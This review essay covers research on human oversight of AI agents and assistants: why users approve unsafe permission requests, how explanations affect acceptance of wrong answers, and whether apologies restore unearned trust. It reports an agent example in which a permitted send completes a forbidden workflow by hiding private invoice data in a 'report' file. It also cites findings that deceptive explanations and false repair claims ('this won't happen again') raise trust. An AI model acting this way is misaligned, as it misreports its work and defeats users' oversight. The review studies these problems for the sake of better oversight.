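Even an attentive user can't catch a bad action if the permission request doesn't show what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called "report", then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

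To test how much a prompt's content matters, the researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four prompt designs, 20 to each. Each answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first design was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The fourth design didn't state whether the action broke the user's rules.

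| Prompt design | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Sensitivity, d′ | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| With consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

People distinguished legitimate requests from others better when they saw more information, according to sensitivity figures calculated here from the pooled approval rates. They also became less willing to approve requests overall, so they approved fewer legitimate actions too. The acceptance threshold rose from about −0.75 with the conventional prompt to −0.19 with the display of consequences.

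Most of the improvement came from the added information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first design and the third, and by only 8.3 more when the researchers organised the same facts around their consequences. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the second reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts may have helped a good deal or not at all. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the facts were organised this way.

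The trade-off would look different outside the experiment, where unsafe requests are much rarer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are unsafe. At the rates in the table, switching from the conventional prompt to the display of consequences would stop about 3 more unsafe actions, but people would refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take twice as long over each decision. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but intolerable for routine file edits. People would probably also become less careful if unsafe requests were rare, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

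The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. But the result for the conventional prompt is useful because habituation probably doesn't explain it. People saw only 14 requests, including two for practice. Half of the main 12 were unsafe, and people approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Existing products often give users little more information than the conventional prompt did. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in the products they reviewed show a raw command on a single line, while more informative displays, such as a preview of changes to a file, appear with other kinds of request.

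### Four possible causes of careless approval

People might approve bad actions because they trust the agent, have stopped noticing the prompts, are in a hurry or get too little information from the prompts. Salerno and colleagues found evidence of all four in their interviews and survey. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Anthropic's results suggest that people may check requests less carefully than they report.

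In the survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. This can be sensible, unless people assume the agent is just as reliable on tasks where it performs worse.

Data on how people use Claude Code over time also fit this explanation. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber concludes that these users have deliberately switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. But someone who has switched off the prompts can stop an action only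 by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if attention stayed the same or fell. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists other possible reasons for the growing autonomy, including more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

About a third of the survey respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after the agent kept asking for similar ones, "I stopped caring". This could be habituation, or people could have come to trust the agent after seeing that its requests were usually harmless.

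In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish habituation from growing trust, using records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Approval of code written by people on the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Their comments also fell, from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The researchers argue that this drop suggests habituation, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

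That argument is weak. People who have good reason to trust something usually check it less, and a reviewer who approves code has fewer problems to comment on than one who asks for changes. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers were right to approve more of it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of code reviews, found a change in reviewers' behaviour but no decline in the language of their reviews. A reviewer who approves 37% of the code is also behaving quite differently from a user who approves 97% of prompts.

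**Time pressure.** An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined these three causes, so the figure can't show how much time pressure alone matters. None of the experiments in this section varied a deadline. In Yu's data, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which might mean reviewers had a growing backlog and less time for each piece of code.

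**Uninformative prompts.** Practitioners often felt they couldn't see what the agent was doing. One described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and linked 31 of them to prompts that didn't make a command's effect clear. Eighty involved users who had let the agent act without asking, though some reports may belong to both groups. People choose which incidents to report, so these counts don't show how common each cause is.

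Poor information has the strongest experimental support of the four explanations, because Hossain and colleagues changed what people saw and their decisions changed with it. It can't explain all of Anthropic's result, since the dangerous command was clearly visible. Inattention is more likely in that case, and the lower rate after 50 prompts fits habituation. But the testers may also have trusted the agent or wanted to finish quickly. The evidence for trust and time pressure comes mostly from self-reports.

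According to Salerno and colleagues, this uncertainty matters for systems that use a user's past approvals to decide future requests. If the user approved earlier requests because they were tired or in a hurry, the system would treat those approvals as preferences.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts that different changes would make people more careful.

| Cause | What should reduce bad approvals | What should have little effect |
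|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | Seeing the agent make a mistake | A new look for the prompt |
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different | More detail in a familiar-looking prompt |
| Time pressure | Removing the deadline | A new look for the prompt |
| Uninformative prompts | Showing what the action will do | More time to read the same text |

An experiment could vary all four factors at once by randomly assigning people to an agent with a good or bad record, 5 or 50 earlier prompts, a tight deadline or none, and short or detailed prompts. Bad actions would have to be rare, as they are in everyday use. The researchers would also need to record refusals of harmless actions to calculate sensitivity.

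Researchers could also stop people just after they approve a bad action and ask what they approved. Those who can't say probably didn't read the prompt, because they were used to such prompts or in a hurry. Those who can describe the action but not its risk needed better information. Those who noticed the risk and approved anyway may have trusted the agent or wanted the action done.

None of these studies compared polite prompts with curt ones, so they don't show whether politeness makes people check less. The same experiment could test this by wording half the prompts as polite requests ("Would you mind if I deleted these files?") and half as bare commands, with the same details and buttons. If politeness reassures people, they should approve more bad actions when the prompt is polite, starting with the first prompt. If they get used to the politeness, any difference should shrink over the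 session.

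## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

People caught more unsafe actions when approval prompts included more information, so explanations should help them catch wrong answers. But giving an explanation is also polite, and people may take the mere presence of one as a sign that the system is competent.

People may treat an explanation as evidence for an answer or as a sign that the AI is competent. If they treat it as evidence, a sound explanation should persuade them to accept a right answer and a flawed one should alert them to a wrong answer, so they would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they treat it as a sign of competence, they don't need to read it, and they would accept both right and wrong answers more readily.

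Some evidence suggests that people can find an explanation satisfying even when it doesn't help them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone saw the best answer after each practice problem. One group also read the reasons for it, another read an explanation that added no information, and a third read nothing more. In a later test without help, people who had read the real explanations earned higher bonuses than the other two groups. The empty explanations worked no better than none, but people rated them as satisfying as the real ones.

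That experiment measured learning, not acceptance of wrong answers. Shymanski and colleagues summarise earlier studies of trust, which had conflicting results. In one study of a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. In another, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had made the decision.

### Explanations that raised acceptance of everything

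By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. When people predicted others' income bracket, for example, they were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. With a gap like this, an explanation would have looked helpful even if it only encouraged people to defer to the AI.

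Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and the AI was right 65% of the time. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

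Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. We would expect this if people took explanations as a sign of competence.

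Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better if they saw its explanation. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

The comparison was also a hard test for explanations, because people without them still saw the AI's confidence score, which was a useful warning. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Chatbot users often get no confidence score, so an explanation might help them more.

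### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that results like these occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Reading an argument about an LSAT question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question, so people may not bother with the argument. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make checking easier, whereas Buçinca's interfaces made people stop and think.

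In five studies, a total of 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw it. The published estimate appears to be in log-odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path. People were also more accurate overall on these mazes with the path.

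A second study gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. This fits the idea that people accept more wrong answers when checking takes more effort, and counts against the idea that any explanation increases trust. However, the researchers had removed cues that might raise trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions".

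When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

Checking is worthwhile when the effort it takes is smaller than the expected loss from an error, as in Horvitz's rule for asking permission. Another of the studies varied that loss by paying people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so accepting all its answers would cost people an average of about 12 cents a maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. People accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate, as the account predicts.

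The same calculation implies that people will have less reason to read explanations as AI systems improve. If an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 15 minutes. If the chance is 1%, the check has to take less than 36 seconds.

### An explanation that can be checked and one that cannot

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because the explanation exposed every error, which a chatbot's explanation may not do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In one version, a chatbot wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Brazil's share is therefore slightly less than half, so a reader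 can reject the answer without knowing any geography.

Now suppose the explanation had instead given the continent's population as 300 million. Brazil's share would then be 71%, and the explanation would support the wrong answer. A reader could check the division, but would need to know or look up the real population to catch the error. A link to a population table would make the explanation checkable, though the reader would still have to open it.

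The two explanations look equally helpful and differ by one number, so someone who doesn't do the arithmetic would respond to both the same way.

### Explanations from chatbots

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. The sensitivity and threshold figures below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

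| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly lowered the threshold. When people saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%.

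Sources worked better, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%, close to the level with neither sources nor an explanation.

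Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as the Brazil one did. People still accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, though the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. They saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory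 analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive wording had no clear additional effect, so the presence of an explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was.

### When people can't solve the problem themselves

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines what happens when people depend on an explanation because they can't work out the answer. High school graduates each judged four right and four wrong answers from the DeepSeek R1 model to difficult maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Groups of 25 saw the answers alone or with one of four additions, including the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering). The sensitivity figures are again calculated from the acceptance rates.

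| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, as useful evidence should. Overall accuracy was the same with traces as with two-sided arguments (60.4%). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

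People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% is about seven decisions and could easily be due to chance. The experiment suggests that some explanations help people who can't solve a problem themselves, but it is too small to show which kind is best.

### Verbal and visual problems

Differences in the effort required may explain why the same kind of explanation can work on one task and fail on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models on verbal and visual problems.

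In the first experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation.

In a second experiment on visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation corrected 16% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, and some groups received answers from a different AI model.

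On LSAT questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 seemed to help a great deal. People who saw them accepted 89% of the right answers and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for people who saw only the answers. With explanations, people's overall accuracy was 73%, higher than the 60% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself, but have to match a written description of a visual pattern to the picture piece by piece, as with the written directions through the maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the effort of checking, however. Each group in the LSAT experiment had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, which is probably an error, so the strength of the evidence on mistakes is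 unclear. Bansal and colleagues had found no overall benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, but in their study experts wrote the explanations and the comparison group saw the AI's confidence.

### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

If explanations often lower the acceptance threshold, they may be most useful for people whose threshold is too high. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this idea with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

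Doctors' trust in the AI affected both kinds of error. When their own diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to an AI that never explained itself, one that explained itself whenever it disagreed with them, or an adaptive one that explained its answer when their trust was below 5. When trust was that low, people using the adaptive AI rejected 13% to 31% fewer correct answers than people who never saw explanations, depending on the task and the AI. Total errors, counting both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones, fell by 9% to 38%, so any increase in accepted wrong answers was smaller than the drop in rejected correct ones.

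In a separate test, when people's trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%. Total errors, counting both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, fell by 19% to 36%, so people weren't simply rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were right.

Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation saw misleading ones more often and stopped trusting the explanations.

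These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people. Although people were randomly assigned, the explanations could have changed who reached high or low trust, so the people compared at each level may differ in other ways. Making people pause for ten seconds when their trust was high, with no explanation, also reduced total errors, so part of the explanations' benefit could come from slowing people down.

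An ordinary chatbot couldn't easily copy this method because it would need to know how much the user trusts it, and the researchers had little success predicting trust from people's behaviour. A developer could also use that knowledge to win over users who were right to be wary. According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), false explanations can persuade people more than honest ones.

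### When an explanation is only a courtesy

An explanation helps people judge an answer when it looks different for a wrong answer than for a right one, when spotting that difference is easier than solving the problem, and when they have a reason to look. The highlighted path through a large maze met all three conditions. The invented explanation about Brazil would help a geographer, but it fails the first condition for anyone who doesn't know the continent's population. If readers can't or don't check an explanation, it can affect whether they accept the answer only in the way that polite wording does.

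Readers' opinions of an explanation don't show which kind it is. In Palod's experiment, people found one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Those arguments couldn't describe that process, because a different model had written them afterwards. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when researchers put errors into a model's reasoning, people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion.

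*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a design that splits a model's reasoning into steps that each contain everything needed to check them. Users can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and correct it if it is wrong. This should make checking easier, and users rated the design as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. But people also gave good ratings to Shymanski's empty explanations, so it is hard to judge a design that researchers have tested only with ratings. A better test would put an error in one of the steps and count how many people still accept the answer.

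## Do apologies restore trust that has not been earned back?

A user can check an explanation against the answer it comes with, but an apology follows a wrong answer, and any reassurance it gives is about future answers that the user can't check yet. If the system then makes as many mistakes as before, any trust the apology restored was unearned. The cleanest experiment would therefore keep the error rate the same with and without an apology and measure how much people continue to rely on the system.

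### What an apology can convey

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. The main ones are admitting fault, feeling regret, giving an accurate account of what happened and committing to change.

The parts of an apology differ in what they show about future performance. Regret can show that a person will try harder next time, but a machine's mistakes rarely come from lack of effort. Admitting fault shows that a system can detect its own errors, unless it apologises only because the user pointed one out. Explaining the cause is useful if it shows that the cause is gone, and a promise is useful only if something has changed that would let the system keep it.

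An apology is evidence of improvement only if systems that have improved apologise more often than systems that haven't. Suppose developers fix half of all faulty systems. If every system apologises after a mistake, a system that apologises still has a 50% chance of having been fixed. But if 90% of fixed systems announce a repair and only 10% of unfixed ones do, a system that announces a repair has a 90% chance of having been fixed. People often find it hard to say sorry, which is one reason an apology from a person means something. Chatbots apologise readily, as Ashktorab and colleagues point out, so users can probably learn very little from their apologies.

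### Apologising just before the decision

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested apologies from a guide robot in an online simulation of an office. The robot led each player to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and players had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a different one about as far away. Among players who received no message, 71% followed the robot if it had taken the direct route and 24% if it had taken the detour.

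After the detour, some players saw an apology for the slow journey or a promise to be a better guide, either when they arrived at the meeting room or during the emergency. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) gives the combined results for apologies and promises, and reports a second experiment with new players.

| Share who followed the robot after a detour | Message on arrival | Message at the time of leaving |
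|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 40% | 79% |
| Second experiment | 23% | 70% |
| Second, with a shorter survey before the alarm | 33% | 58% |
| Second, message shown for 5 seconds | – | 68% |
| Second, message shown for 3 seconds | – | 53% |
| Second, no emergency | 42% | 50% |

In the first experiment, a one-line message at the right moment restored players' reliance on the robot to about the same level as for a robot that had made no mistakes, although they had not seen it guide any better. This is strong evidence that courtesy can affect what people do as well as how they rate a system.

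Messages on arrival did much less. Robinette and colleagues concluded that they failed, but 40% is well above the 24% for players who saw no message, and with fewer than 60 people on each side the gap only just misses statistical significance. The second experiment makes an effect look less likely, since only 23% followed the robot after an early message. (The chi-squared values printed for the first experiment don't match their p-values, so its individual comparisons are hard to check.)

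The late messages may have worked because they gave hurried people a reason to choose one exit over another. An empty speech bubble didn't significantly increase following, so the words mattered. But "This exit is closer" also worked, though it was false and contained no apology. When Nayyar and Wagner removed the emergency, the timing of the message made no significant difference. They also suggest that memories of the apology and the mistake fade, but shortening the survey didn't significantly change the results.

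Both experiments excluded people who couldn't identify the message afterwards. The second excluded 234 of 558, so the effect on everyone who was shown an apology could be much smaller. Players also lost nothing by following the robot, because its exit was about as near as the marked one. The apology restored reliance, but these experiments can't show whether people would have followed the robot on another detour. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, all the volunteers in a staged emergency followed a real robot however badly it had performed, so an apology would have had no lost reliance to restore.

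### The same error rate afterwards

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, came closer to the cleanest experiment. Sixteen people each managed 60 deliveries of medicine in a simulated hospital, choosing each time whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. Robots sent on their own failed a quarter of the time throughout the experiment, whatever they said about earlier failures. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate whether their trust was high or low, and how often each event switched it.

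| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Success | 100% | 21% |

An apology with a promise rarely restored lost trust, and a single successful delivery by the robot was about five times as likely to do so. Long explanations restored trust better than apologies, but they were misleading. One explanation was that a staff member had cleaned the robot's camera, "so this won't happen again", but the failure rate stayed the same.

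A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending a robot earned 12.5 points on average. Steering it by hand always earned 30, so the best policy was never to send one. A robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand. For simple deliveries, the model's estimates imply that people would eventually send the robot about 87% of the time if it always denied fault, and 76% if it always apologised and promised. Both rates are far too high, but the apology and promise lead to less overreliance than the denial.

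Sixteen people are too few for precise estimates. The experiment also had no group in which the robot said nothing after a failure, so it can't show whether apologising raised trust at all. Each delivery involved a robot with a new name, so people heard an apology from one robot and then decided whether to send another. This probably weakened the apology's effect.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) did include a group that saw no message. Its 300 participants judged an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The AI labelled 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, the other participants saw one of four messages, in which the AI apologised, denied fault, promised to do better or announced that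 its model had been updated.

Announcing an update had the largest effect. Trust was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than with no message. It was also higher than at the start of the experiment, although the AI was equally accurate at both times. People had some reason to believe a statement about a technical change, as they would a statement about test scores, but the update was fictional.

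Pareek and colleagues rank the apology second and call it substantially effective, but the only significant advantage they report for it is over denial, which did worst. Their figures imply that trust was about 0.3 points higher after an apology than with no message. The difference was similar for shapes and animals but less than two standard errors for both, so a small effect is plausible but not established.

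The AI in this experiment did recover, so a successful apology would have helped people's trust catch up with its performance. The same apology might have raised trust in an AI that was still wrong 80% of the time, at least until its next obvious mistake. One participant forgave the AI after its apology, then lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. The researchers recorded how often people agreed with the AI, but they compared the messages using trust ratings, so the results don't show whether an apology changed how much people relied on the AI.

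### When the failures continue

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. None of the messages fully restored people's belief in the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore belief in its benevolence (its goodwill towards people), all about equally well. Denials did worst on every measure.

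This is largely how people should respond. An apology can reasonably suggest good intentions, but it doesn't make a robot that has failed three times any more capable. *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a study of driverless ground vehicles, found the same pattern in its preliminary results, where promises restored perceived benevolence but not perceived ability or integrity.

People may still rely on a machine because they like it. *Trust in Human Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which 326 people judged a guide robot that had made an error. They thought the robot more capable if it identified the mistake and said it would fix it than if it only apologised. But the plain apology made the robot more likeable, and was the only response that increased people's intention to use the robot. If those intentions carry over to behaviour, an apology could increase reliance without changing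 anyone's opinion of the robot's competence, and a questionnaire about competence would not detect the increase.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that had given a general apology. Promises help people calibrate their trust because they are definite enough to compare with the robot's later behaviour.

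Tabatabaei and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. After a failure, the robot carried on without reacting, gave a vague apology and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, or apologised for the specific fault. When it gave the specific apology, it also started to fix the problem if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and more intelligent when it gave either kind of apology than when it didn't react.

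The robot that apologized vaguely got higher ratings even though it fixed nothing and its later failures were already scheduled. But it had detected that something was wrong, whereas the unresponsive robot kept moving as if it were holding a piece it had failed to pick up. People have good reason to prefer a partner that detects its errors, so the higher ratings don't show that they were fooled.

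Fixing a mistake may matter more for restoring trust than consulting the user about it. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. This suggests that asking permission doesn't always make a system seem more trustworthy.

The results for apologies are weak and inconsistent across studies. Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* lists three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged trust. A later meta-analysis, whose abstract the University of Michigan School of Information published, combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Trust-repair messages had a small overall effect on trust compared with no repair, and apologies and explanations worked best.

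### Blaming itself or something else

A robot can also use an apology to explain whose fault the mistake was. If a delivery failed because someone gave the robot the wrong room number, the failure is little evidence that the robot is unreliable, and people would be right to go on trusting it. A false excuse would keep their trust too high.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether accepting blame repairs trust better than deflecting it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites studies in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, which were sometimes worse than no attempt at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it least. Ashktorab and colleagues cite evidence that human-like agents do better when they blame themselves, and machine-like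 agents when they blame something else.

Whether an apology helps also depends on the kind of failure. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, had a robot break a promise to a person in a competitive game, then either apologise or deny fault. According to *When Robots Say No*, the apology could help when people blamed the failure on a lack of competence.

The results may also differ because only some participants could check the excuse. Pareek's participants had seen the AI mislabel ordinary shapes and animals, and several found its denial deceptive. In Mangalindan's hospital study, people learned of a failure from a message and couldn't tell whether the robot's excuse was true. Denial preserved trust best in that study. If this explanation is right, false excuses are most effective when users can't check them, which is also when users most need protection from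 them.

### Apologies from chatbots

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot itself, a web page and an expert chatbot corrected people's false beliefs equally well, but only the chatbot's own correction preserved its reputation for trustworthiness and expertise. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty, although some didn't fully regain their trust. The chatbot deserves some of this credit, because one that catches its errors is more useful than one that doesn't. But the original mistake was equally bad in every case, and correcting it doesn't show that the next answer will be right.

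There is less evidence on reliance. The vendor OwnYourAI has summarized a study titled *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. The summary reports that people's use of advice fell by 0.45 after an AI's error and by 0.34 after a human expert's, on a scale where 1 normally means adopting the advice completely. A simple apology from the AI often failed to repair the damage and could make it worse. The summary doesn't report how often people accepted wrong advice after an apology.

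Ashktorab and colleagues' own experiment measured preference, not trust or reliance. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user called Alice noticed it. Participants then chose between two apologies, drawn from three types: a rote apology that just said "I'm sorry", an empathic one that acknowledged how the mistake might have affected Alice, and an explanatory one that described the mistake's cause. All three types came with the same correct fix.

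People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathic ones when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because of her gender, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The researchers asked whether people would trust a chatbot to be right next time after each kind of mistake, but not after each kind of apology. People were more willing to trust it after a factual error than after a biased or invented answer. No group saw a correction without an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologising raised trust.

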